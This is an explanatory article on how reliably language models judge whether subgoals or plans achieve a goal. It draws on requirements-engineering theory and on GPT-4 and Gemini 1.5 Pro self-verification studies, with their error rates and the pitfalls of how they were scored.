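# How reliably language models judge whether subgoals together achieve a goal

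## What it means for subgoals to be enough, and how a judge can be wrong

Goal refinement means replacing a goal with a set of subgoals that should together achieve it. Software engineers refine goals when they work out what a new system has to do, and planning programs do it when they turn an instruction such as "open the bathroom window" into steps for a robot. The subgoals are jointly sufficient if achieving all of them would achieve the goal. Researchers have begun to ask language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply, whether subgoals are jointly sufficient. A language model used this way is a judge. It receives a goal with its subgoals, a plan, or an argument, and judges whether what it was given is enough.

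### A delivery of vaccine

Suppose a health office has the goal "usable vaccine is at the village clinic by Friday". A planner splits it into three subgoals: the depot dispatches the vaccine on Wednesday, the vaccine arrives at the clinic by Friday, and the nurse receives it. If the vaccine spoils on Thursday in the sun on the back of a truck, all three subgoals can still be met without achieving the goal. The subgoals are not enough because the planner forgot to include keeping the vaccine cold.

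A fourth subgoal, "the vaccine stays cold from the depot to the nurse's hands", rules that case out. The four subgoals are still not enough on their own, because the goal requires the vaccine to be usable and none of them mentions usability. We also have to assume that vaccine from this depot stays usable as long as it stays cold. This is a domain assumption, a fact about the world that a refinement relies on but that no subgoal brings about. The vaccine must also have been usable on Wednesday, since an expired batch could arrive cold and on time and still be unusable.

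Gaps like this one also occur in engineering. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, the requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde splits the goal that a train moves on to the next block of track into two subgoals: the signal changes to "go", and the train moves on when the signal is at "go". A checking tool produced a scenario in which the train rolls back to the previous block. The missing subgoal is that the train stays in its block until the signal changes, which anyone who knows trains would have taken for granted.

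### The condition and where it comes from

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a compact way to state joint sufficiency:

SubGoals, DomainAssumptions ⊢ ParentGoal

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right can be proved from what is on its left. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (Santos, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition in nearly this form and relates it to S, K ⊢ R, an older formula by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. R stands for the requirements, meaning what the customer wants to be true of the world. S is the specification, which states what the software must do, and K is knowledge of the domain. Zave recalls that she and Jackson were puzzled by, among other things, what it means to refine requirements, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood it. They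 published the framework in 1997 in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering".

The formula includes K because software can directly sense and control only a small part of the world. A lift controller can switch a motor and read some sensors, but the customer wants the car to come to the right floor. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) connects the two with facts about lifts, such as that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor is on and set to "up". In goal refinement, the subgoals replace S and the parent goal replaces R.

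Jackson also insists that the relation is an entailment rather than an implication. The implication "if these subgoals come true, so will the goal" may happen to be true, but it is then another claim about the world that needs its own support. For an entailment, the requirement has to follow "with no further knowledge of the environment". A language model that silently supplies the fact about cold vaccine and then answers "sufficient" has therefore judged a better set than the one it received.

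A proof of this kind establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's full list of conditions for requirements work to be finished. Two of the conditions call for proofs, but the domain knowledge gets only an informal check that it is true. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives an example of what can happen when that check fails. An Airbus A320 had a serious accident while landing in the rain at Warsaw, possibly because its braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The derivation may have been flawless, but the assumption was false because a plane can move on a film of water without its wheels turning.

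### Consistency and minimality

Sufficiency has two companion conditions. With G for the goal, SG₁ to SGₙ for the subgoals and Dom for the domain assumptions, van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, calls a refinement correct if it meets all three:

- completeness: {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G
- consistency: {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false
- minimality: for each subgoal SGᵢ, the other subgoals together with Dom ⊭ G

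The sign ⊨ means that the right side is true in every situation where the left side is true, and ⊭ means that the right side is false in at least one such situation. Completeness therefore means the same thing as joint sufficiency. Engineers can check these conditions with theorem provers for temporal logic, which describes what is true at which times.

The consistency condition rules out subgoals that entail the goal only because they contradict the domain assumptions. Suppose the depot ships vaccine only in its refrigerated van, and the van is in the workshop until Saturday. If the domain assumptions include those two facts, dispatch on Wednesday contradicts them. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so the subgoals and assumptions together entail both that usable vaccine is at the clinic by Friday and that it is not. Jureta points out that without the consistency condition,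 every inconsistent software specification would count as a solution. The original vaccine example is consistent. One possible course of events is enough to show this, such as a cool box leaving on Wednesday and reaching the nurse on Friday morning.

This set of subgoals isn't minimal, because two of them are unnecessary. The subgoals about cold and arrival by Friday are needed, since without them the vaccine could spoil or arrive on Monday. Dispatch on Wednesday adds nothing at this level, because the vaccine can arrive by Friday even if it leaves on another day. Dispatch is a means to arrival, so it belongs one step further down, in the refinement of that subgoal. Receipt by the nurse is also unnecessary as long as the goal requires only that the vaccine be at the clinic. If the office cares whether somebody puts the box in the refrigerator, the goal should be reworded to include that.

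In van Lamsweerde's account, a set of subgoals that is not minimal produces unnecessary requirements, and an incomplete set leaves requirements out. An unnecessary subgoal wastes effort but doesn't endanger the goal, so a judge that answers "insufficient" because the depot need not dispatch on Wednesday is wrong.

### Three easier questions

Joint sufficiency is easy to confuse with questions that a judge can settle one item at a time.

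The most tempting mistake is to check whether the subgoals are relevant instead of whether they are enough. Van Lamsweerde calls a requirement "pertinent" if it is used in the argument for some goal. Arrival by Friday is clearly pertinent, and so is dispatch, because it is part of the argument for arrival. But these checks would never reveal that the list omits the cold, because they examine only the subgoals already on it.

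A judge might instead check whether each part of the request has a matching subgoal. The three original subgoals cover the vaccine, the clinic and Friday, but not "usable". A planner could add "the nurse checks that the vaccine is usable". Every part of the request would then have a matching subgoal, but all the subgoals could be met and the vaccine still be unusable, because the nurse's check only has to happen, and the vaccine can fail it.

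A subgoal is feasible if somebody can carry it out. Van Lamsweerde calls this realizability, which requires that an agent be able to observe and control whatever the goal depends on. The nurse cannot keep the vaccine cold on the road, having no control over the truck and no view of its thermometer, but a driver with a cool box can. Jackson gives the example of a lift that cancels a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No lift controller could do this, because ordinary lift equipment cannot detect who pressed the button or who left. Subgoals can all be feasible and still not be enough together, as is the case with the three original vaccine subgoals.

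All three questions are about something that is written down. Judging sufficiency requires noticing what is missing, and to do that one has to imagine a situation in which all the subgoals hold but the goal fails.

### What follows in logic and what a reader would conclude

Much research on inference by language models uses a looser standard than ⊢, called textual entailment. One text entails another in this sense if a person reading the first would conclude that the second is true. For example, a reader who learns that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries may conclude that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults there. Annotators for an early and influential collection of such examples were instructed to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020)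 explains that in linguistics, one sentence entails another if the second is true under every interpretation that makes the first true. He notes that critics find the word "entailment" misleading for textual entailment because of this difference, and he would have preferred "inference".

The vaccine example gets different answers under the two standards. Suppose someone reads the three original subgoals as a news item: the depot dispatched the vaccine on Wednesday, it reached the clinic by Friday, and the nurse received it. Most people would reasonably conclude that the clinic had usable vaccine by Friday, because people who transport vaccine normally keep it cold. "True" is therefore a defensible label under the annotation guideline. Logically, however, the subgoals do not entail that conclusion, because all three could be true even if the vaccine was unusable when it arrived.

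Textual entailment therefore allows the kind of omission that a check on a refinement should find. Readers fill the gap with background knowledge without noticing, and the better their knowledge, the more easily they do so. The looser standard is still useful because ordinary goals rarely come with a full list of domain assumptions. A judge that applied ⊢ strictly would reject nearly all sets of subgoals, many of them for omitting facts that nobody disputes. Santos and colleagues draw on both traditions. They start with the logical formula and then treat the check as natural language inference, which is another name for recognizing textual entailment. When a judge and the person grading it disagree, they may be using different standards.

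### False acceptance and false rejection

Once the standard is fixed, a yes-or-no verdict can go wrong in two ways.

| | The subgoals are jointly sufficient | The subgoals are not jointly sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge answers "sufficient"** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Judge answers "insufficient"** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A judge that accepts the three original vaccine subgoals commits a false acceptance, which many papers call a false positive. The office then goes ahead with the plan and discovers the problem on Friday, or never. A judge that rejects the repaired set, including the domain assumption, commits a false rejection, or false negative. This causes a delay, some needless replanning, and perhaps a worse plan. The judge's critique, its account of what is wrong, can also fail when the verdict is right. For example, a judge may correctly answer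 "insufficient" to the original three but give as its reason that nobody has named the driver, which doesn't help the planner.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, mixes the two errors in proportions that depend on the test. Let *p* be the share of test cases that are sufficient, *FA* the share of insufficient cases that the judge accepts, and *FR* the share of sufficient cases that it rejects. Then

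accuracy = *p*(1 − *FR*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *FA*)

A judge's accuracy can change with the share of sufficient cases in the test, even when its error rates stay the same. For example, a judge might accept half of all insufficient refinements and reject one sufficient refinement in twenty. On 1,000 refinements of which 900 are sufficient, it correctly accepts 855 and correctly rejects 50, for an accuracy of 90.5%. On 1,000 of which only 100 are sufficient, it correctly accepts 95 and correctly rejects 450, for an accuracy of 54.5%. A judge that always answered "sufficient" would score 90% on the first test without detecting any insufficient refinements, and one that always answered "insufficient" would score 90% on the second.

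The share of a judge's acceptances that are wrong also depends on how many of the sets are sufficient. If 900 of the 1,000 sets are sufficient, this judge accepts 905, and 50 of those acceptances are wrong, about one in eighteen. If only 100 are sufficient, it accepts 545, and 450 of those are wrong. A reported rate of wrong acceptances should therefore specify whether it is a share of the insufficient sets or of the acceptances. Santos and colleagues report separate accuracies for requirements that a design satisfies and for those that it does not, so readers can see both kinds of error.

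### Plans made of actions

Many experiments on language models as judges use classical plans, because a program can work out whether a plan is valid. A classical planning problem has an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a set of available actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before that action and the goal holds at the end.

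A plan can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose usable vaccine is at the depot, along with an open truck and a refrigerated van. Loading requires the vaccine and the vehicle to be in the same place. Driving the open truck to the clinic moves the truck there and makes the vaccine on it unusable. The plan "load the truck, drive it to the clinic, unload" is executable from start to finish, but it ends with spoiled vaccine at the clinic. The same plan with the van is valid. The action descriptions serve as the domain assumptions here, so if their author had forgotten that heat spoils vaccine, the plan with the truck would also have counted as valid.

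In *Language models are robotic planners*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024) describe a collection of programs for a simulated household robot, including one that plainly fails to achieve its task. The task is "Open front door", and the program's only step is "Walk to home office". A robot can easily do that, but the door stays shut. They left the task out of their tests, which measured correctness by how closely a model's program matched one that a person had written. By that measure, a model that answered "Walk to home office" would have received full marks.

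## GPT-4 checking its own plans, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a language model could improve its own work by looking for mistakes and trying again. This involves self-verification, in which a model judges its own plans. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they regarded as the state of the art. Their results are now out of date, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-5 did better in tests from 2025. But the group used a reliable standard to measure how often GPT-4 accepted bad plans and rejected good ones, and also recorded what happened when a planner acted on its verdicts.

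### One model in two roles

Blocksworld is a classical planning problem in which a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time, onto the table or onto another block. The hand can pick up only a block with nothing on top of it. A goal might be that the red block is on the orange one and the blue block is on the red one. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. GPT-4, with one attempt per problem, found valid plans for about 34% of 600 problems.

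In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write and check plans for 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 received the rules, one solved example and a new problem, and wrote a plan. A separate query gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan, and asked it to judge whether the plan was valid and to critique it if not. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, it received the critique and wrote another. This continued until GPT-4 accepted a plan, for up to 15 rounds.

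The researchers used a program called VAL to determine whether each loop's final plan was valid. VAL is a sound verifier, meaning it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the formal description it receives. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with VAL instead of GPT-4 as the judge.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems with a single attempt, 55 when it judged its own plans and 88 when VAL judged them. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the gain from 40 to 55 could come from the extra attempts GPT-4 gets in the loop rather than from the judging.

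At the end of the loops with GPT-4 as judge, 55 plans were valid and 45 were not. GPT-4 had rejected only one of the valid plans, but it had accepted 38 of the invalid ones. As a result, 38 of the 92 plans it accepted (41%) were invalid.

### Four kinds of problem

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) extended the experiment to other problems in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, first released in 2024. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point of a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "feast" for "unstack". The rules are the same, so the two versions are equally hard for an ordinary planning program.

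Besides running loops, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a single verdict on each proposed solution in a fixed set. The set included correct solutions, solutions with a deliberate fault, random solutions and some that GPT-4 had written. For comparison, the last column below shows the accuracy of a judge that rejects everything.

| | False acceptance | False rejection | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if always rejecting |
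|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.55%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 79.6% | 79.4% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost everything. Its false acceptance rates there are low for the same reason that a stopped smoke detector never gives a false alarm. In graph colouring it would even have been more accurate if it had rejected every colouring without looking. Only in the Game of 24 and Blocksworld did the verdicts distinguish right from wrong solutions to any useful degree. (The accuracy reported for Blocksworld seems to be a mistake, since 88 errors in 500 verdicts would make it 82.4%.)

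The loops suffered accordingly. This table gives the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each arrangement.

| | One attempt | Loop with GPT-4 as judge | Loop with a sound verifier that names the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Checking its own answers improved GPT-4's results in Blocksworld but worsened them in every other domain tested. This can happen because GPT-4 may wrongly reject a correct answer and never find another.

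*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier study, examined this in graph colouring. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 loops but never recognized one as correct. In 39 of those 40 loops, it objected to the correct colouring, wrongly claiming that some pairs of points were neighbours with the same colour. In the other loop, the correct colouring came after the last critique and became the final answer only because the rounds had run out. GPT-4 accepted a colouring in only four loops, and all four colourings were wrong.

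All 40 of those loops would have ended with a correct colouring if a sound verifier had decided when to stop, even with GPT-4 still writing the feedback. The researchers got the same number of correct colourings when the sound verifier also supplied the feedback. The loops therefore failed more because of GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts than because of the quality of its feedback.

### Why false acceptance is 84% in one study and 19% in the other

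In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 84% of the invalid plans that Valmeekam and colleagues scored, but only 18.55% of those that Stechly and colleagues scored. Much of this gap comes from the choice of plans.

Valmeekam and colleagues scored only the last plan in each loop. A loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a plan, so the score includes every false acceptance but usually omits correct rejections, after which the loop moves on to another plan. If the judge rejects four invalid plans and accepts a fifth, it has made one mistake in five, but its false acceptance rate is 100% because only the fifth plan is scored. Stechly and colleagues scored one verdict on every plan in a fixed collection, so correct rejections counted too.

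A calculation illustrates how quickly wrong acceptances can build up. Suppose that the judge accepts each invalid plan with probability 0.1855, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of 15 invalid plans is then

1 − (1 − 0.1855)¹⁵ ≈ 0.95

After five invalid plans, the chance is 64%. Real loops differ somewhat from this calculation because GPT-4 writes each plan after reading a critique of the previous one, so the plans are not independent. Most loops also end long before the fifteenth round.

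Valmeekam and colleagues report an average of 3.48 rounds, which allows a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans across all rounds. If that average covers all 100 problems, GPT-4 judged about 348 plans, accepting 92 and rejecting 256. If nearly all the rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 saw about 293 invalid plans and accepted 38 of them, or 13%. The rate would be higher if more of the rejected plans were valid. A judge that wrongly accepts perhaps one invalid plan in seven can therefore still accept 84% of the invalid final plans.

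The same scoring makes false rejection look rarer than it is. If GPT-4 rejects a valid plan in the second round, that mistake is no longer counted once the loop produces another plan. This may be why GPT-4 rejected only one of 55 valid plans in the loops, but 24 of 155 in the fixed collection.

Of the 345 invalid plans in the fixed collection, GPT-4 wrote 45, 100 were random, and the researchers constructed 200 to have a particular fault. GPT-4 accepted 17 of its own invalid plans (38%) and none of the random ones. In the Game of 24, it accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong answers (35%) and about 10% of those the researchers constructed. The figures for its own answers come from subtracting the other types from the totals. In self-verification, all the mistakes are the model's own, so 35 to 38% is a better guide to how often it accepts them than the overall figures. These rates do not show that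 GPT-4 favours its own work, because a failed attempt probably looks more like a correct solution than a random sequence does, and the researchers did not test GPT-4 on another model's mistakes.

The wording of the request may also matter. Valmeekam and colleagues let GPT-4 explain its objections freely, while Stechly and colleagues, for their breakdown by type of plan, required a fixed format with a list of unmet preconditions or goals. The Blocksworld collection used by Stechly and colleagues includes 100 plans by GPT-4, which they describe only as a sample of its output. Of these plans, 55 are valid and 45 invalid, the same split as among the final plans in the earlier loops. If the plans are the same, a new request, or perhaps a different version of GPT-4, reduced the false acceptances from 38 to 17.

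### Plans that run to the end but miss the goal

Plans that can be executed but miss the goal, like the one with the open truck, are the closest match in these experiments to a set of insufficient subgoals. In the appendix, Stechly and colleagues report the verdicts and critiques for these plans separately from those for inexecutable plans. A critique counted as correct only if it named the unmet goals or, for an inexecutable plan, the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions.

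| Plans | Rejected | Right kind of fault | Correct critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocksworld** | | | |
| Constructed, misses the goal | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Constructed, inexecutable | 70 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own, misses the goal | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4's own, inexecutable | 25 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| **Mystery Blocksworld** | | | |
| Constructed, misses the goal | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
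| Constructed, inexecutable | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own, misses the goal | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4's own, inexecutable | 89 of 89 | 89 of 89 | 12 of 89 |

GPT-4 rejected 98 of the 100 constructed Blocksworld plans that miss the goal, but it recognized only 12 of those 98 as plans whose actions can all be carried out without reaching the goal. It rejected the other 86 for the wrong reason, presumably because it judged a possible action to be impossible. A planner that received such a critique would try to repair a step that worked, and the critique would not show which part of the goal was missing.

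GPT-4's verdicts are even less informative in Mystery Blocksworld, where it rejected 98 of the 100 plans that miss the goal but also 97 of 100 correct plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 22 of 100 correct plans.

The Blocksworld figure may be wrong, however. The three numbers for constructed plans that miss the goal are identical in the two versions of the problem. The Blocksworld breakdown also adds up to only 49 false acceptances, while Stechly and colleagues report a total of 64. The Mystery numbers may have ended up in the Blocksworld table by mistake. If everything else is right, GPT-4 accepted 17 of these 100 Blocksworld plans, not two. GPT-4's own plans are too few to settle the question, because only five missed the goal in this way, of which it accepted two.

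One of the published transcripts contains both a wrong critique and a false acceptance. The goal had three parts: red on orange, blue on red, and yellow on blue. GPT-4's first plan was invalid because it tried to pick up the red block while the blue one was on top of it. As judge, GPT-4 rejected the plan but blamed an earlier step, wrongly claiming that the blue block was on the yellow one. It rejected the second plan for a correct reason. Every step of the third plan could be carried out, but the resulting tower had red at the bottom, then blue, orange and yellow, which achieves only one part of the goal, blue on red. GPT-4 declared the plan valid, which ended the loop.

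A wrong critique can make the next plan worse even when every verdict is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in the earlier version of the paper, print a complete loop of plans and critiques from Mystery Blocksworld. With the ordinary names restored, the problem starts with a single tower, and the only possible first action is to unstack the top block. GPT-4's first plan began with that action and went wrong at the third step. As judge, GPT-4 objected to the first step, claiming that the top block was not clear, although the problem listed it as clear. The next plan dropped that necessary first step. When later plans tried to pick up the same block as if it were on the table, GPT-4 called this impossible, then possible in two successive rounds, then impossible again. All 15 plans were invalid and GPT-4 rejected all 15, so its accuracy would be 100% if only verdicts were scored.

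The Game of 24 shows one simple reason why right verdicts so often come with wrong reasons. Stechly and colleagues took correct expressions, changed one operation in each, and asked GPT-4 to calculate the value and judge whether it was 24. GPT-4 calculated the right value for only 47.5% of the expressions, but its verdict was right for 92.1%. Most wrong results are not 24 either, so a judge can get the arithmetic wrong and still correctly reject the expression. Similarly, a judge that correctly answers "insufficient" about a set of subgoals may not have found the gap.

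### Detailed feedback and repeated attempts

GPT-4's critiques were often wrong. Both studies tested how much correct critiques would help by having a sound verifier judge the plans and varying the detail of its feedback to the planner. The feedback either indicated only that the plan was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems with the bare verdict, 43 with the first error and 43 with all errors. They concluded that the detail had little influence. Stechly and colleagues report much the same for three of their four problems. In graph colouring, for example, GPT-4 solved 38% with the bare verdict, 37% with the first error and 34% with all errors. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60% with the bare verdict and 87% with the first error, although listing all errors did not improve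 on the first error alone. So the claim that the detail of feedback hardly matters is too strong for the problem that most resembles everyday planning.

The researchers then removed the feedback. They sent GPT-4 the original problem repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers and no record of earlier attempts, until the sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The following table gives the percentage of problems solved.

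| | Best loop with feedback from a sound verifier | 15 separate attempts, sound verifier | 25 separate attempts, sound verifier | Most common of 15 answers, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 38 | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 40 | 44 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 87 | 68 | 72 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

With 25 attempts, blind repetition did better than the best loop in every problem except Blocksworld. Each attempt also takes less computation, because the request does not grow with each failure. Choosing the most common answer was hardly better than asking once, as the last column shows, so the gain came from having both many candidates and a reliable way to pick out a correct one. Stechly and colleagues therefore see GPT-4 mainly as a source of ideas, and would have an external verifier judge them where one is available.

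The method depends heavily on the verifier being sound. VAL never accepts an invalid plan, so another attempt can only help. If a verifier sometimes accepts invalid plans, each further attempt is also another chance of a false acceptance, as in the calculation above. A planner that keeps generating new sets of subgoals until a language model approves one runs this risk.

### Whether checking should be easier than solving

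Much of the optimism about self-verification rests on an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. For many problems, checking a proposed solution takes far less computation than finding one. Graph colouring is a standard example. A program can check a colouring by looking at each line in the network once and comparing the colours at its two ends. To find a colouring, it may have to try a vast number of combinations, and no known method is fast in every case. Checking a plan is also easy, since a program just follows the actions in order. A model that often fails to find solutions might therefore still be good at judging them, and could use that ability to make up for its weakness at finding them.

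Stechly and colleagues reply that this reasoning applies to systems that carry out a checking procedure, which a language model may not do. They suspect it does something closer to "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles relevant text from its training. In that case, the amount of computation a task requires would be a poor guide to how well the model performs it. A check that a short program does easily could be hard for a model that has seen little similar text.

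Their best evidence is the pair of Blocksworld problems. Changing the names adds no steps to the checking procedure, but it raised GPT-4's false rejection rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. If GPT-4 had been following the actions, their names would not have mattered. Graph colouring provides similar evidence. The networks had only 10 to 17 points and about 24 lines on average, but GPT-4 recognized only 5 of 118 correct colourings.

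When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging answers in the Game of 24, its accuracy rose from 87% to 98.8%. It accepted 0.2% of wrong answers and rejected 4.3% of correct ones. When GPT-4 used these verdicts to revise its own answers, it solved 32% of the problems, up from 3%, though each verdict took about seventeen times as much text. So at least for short arithmetic, GPT-4 was far better at checking answers than at finding them.

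The improvement was smaller elsewhere. In Blocksworld, step-by-step reasoning cut false acceptance from 18.55% to 7.6%, but false rejection rose from 15.5% to 23.9%, and the loop solved 53% of problems instead of 55%. False rejection fell to 60.2% in graph colouring and 72.8% in Mystery Blocksworld, still far too high for a useful judge. These results support a modest version of the reply, that one cannot infer that a model checks well just because checking takes few steps. They do not show that language models cannot check, and the better results from 2025 count against that stronger claim.

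The argument from complexity theory is weak for joint sufficiency, regardless of how language models work. A classical plan describes a single course of events, so a checker has to follow it only once. Subgoals leave open how somebody will achieve them, so to confirm that they are sufficient, a judge has to rule out every situation in which all of them hold and the goal fails. No known method does this quickly in every case, even in simple propositional logic. A judge can quickly check a counterexample that somebody has already described, such as the vaccine spoiling in the sun, but the planner needs a judge that can find one.

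## Gemini 1.5 Pro checking plans action by action, 2025

The requests to GPT-4 mostly let the model decide how to check a plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) specified the method, and self-verification worked much better. They ran most of their tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and used model versions from October 2024, so these results also describe older models.

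### The procedure

The judge receives the problem and the plan in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for planning problems. It also receives the domain definition, which lists every action with its preconditions and effects. For each action in turn, the judge has to:

1. copy out the action's preconditions from the domain definition
2. check whether each precondition holds in the current state
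3. apply the action's effects and write out the resulting state.

The instructions forbid skipping actions. After the last action, the judge compares the final state with the goal. It must then give one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.

Suppose the blue block is on the red one, and the red and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the red block on the yellow one. A model proposes a four-action plan, and the judge checks it as follows.

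| Action | Preconditions | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from red | blue is on red: true; blue is clear: true; hand is empty: true | hand holds blue; red and yellow are clear and on the table |
| Stack blue on yellow | yellow is clear: true; hand holds blue: true | blue is on yellow; blue and red are clear; red and yellow are on the table; hand is empty |
| Pick up red | red is clear: true; red is on the table: true; hand is empty: true | hand holds red; blue is on yellow and clear; yellow is on the table |
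| Stack red on yellow | yellow is clear: **false**; hand holds red: true | none, because the plan is wrong |

Yellow was clear at the start, so a judge that checked the fourth action against the initial state would have missed the fault. Writing out the state after the second action reveals it. The plan becomes valid if the second action puts blue on the table instead.

If the fourth action had stacked red on blue, every precondition would have held, but the plan would have ended with red on blue and blue on yellow. The error would have shown up only when that final state was compared with the goal.

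### Results

Gemini wrote each plan after reading 16 solved examples. The loop worked much like GPT-4's, with up to ten rounds of critique. After each rejection, the next prompt included the rejected plan and its critique. VAL again scored the last plan and, in a comparison run, served as a perfect checker.

Besides Blocksworld, the tests covered Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and Mini-Grid, in which a robot uses keys to find its way through rooms. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Its last column shows the gain from Gemini's judging divided by the gain from using the perfect checker.

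| | One attempt | Loop with Gemini as judge | Loop with a perfect checker | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
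| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

In Mystery Blocksworld, the judge did nearly as well as the perfect checker, but Gemini wrote so few valid plans that it reached only 37.3% even with the perfect checker. On the harder Mini-Grid problems, the judge gained 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error, while the perfect checker gained 12.6. Long critiques may have contributed to the judge's smaller gain, because the loop stops when the request exceeds a length limit, and Mini-Grid problems take a lot of text to describe.

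The method also helped other large models. On Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model from Google, improved modestly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld. Results also varied widely across nine other planning domains with 21 problems each. Scores rose from 4.7% to 91.4% in a domain about satellites, but only from 0% to 7.6% in one about planetary rovers.

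### Removing the instructions one by one

Bohnet and colleagues tested which parts of the request mattered by removing them one after another and running the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks. Each row of this table also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it.

| Request to the judge | First plan valid | Final plan valid |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| No domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% |
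| No three-step instruction | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The shortest request still told Gemini to verify the plan by reasoning in steps, but the loop then raised the score by only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The reliability therefore came mostly from making Gemini carry out a specific check on every action and write down the state between actions. Adding eight worked examples of critiques to the full request made almost no difference, and the final score was 79.7%.

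The weaker requests seem to have failed because the judge approved invalid plans early. Each round takes two calls to the model, one for the plan and one for the verdict. With the full request, the 1,000 problems took about 6,100 calls, or three rounds per problem. With the shortest request, they took 3,400 calls, or 1.7 rounds per problem, although the first plans were no better.

Removing the domain definition lowered Gemini's score by only about five points, probably because Blocksworld is so common in textbooks and papers that Gemini had learned the rules in training. It would not have this advantage in an unfamiliar domain. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on stories that required tracking events to work out what the characters believed. Without a written definition of what each event requires and changes, the models inferred those rules unreliably.

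Because the removals are cumulative, the table also doesn't show how much the three-step instruction matters when the judge still has the domain definition.

### Several verdicts on each plan

Bohnet and colleagues also had Gemini judge the same plan several times and took the majority verdict. With five votes per plan, the final score on Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks rose from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% reached with a perfect checker. The score on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 35.2% to 37.8%, a change within the margin of error.

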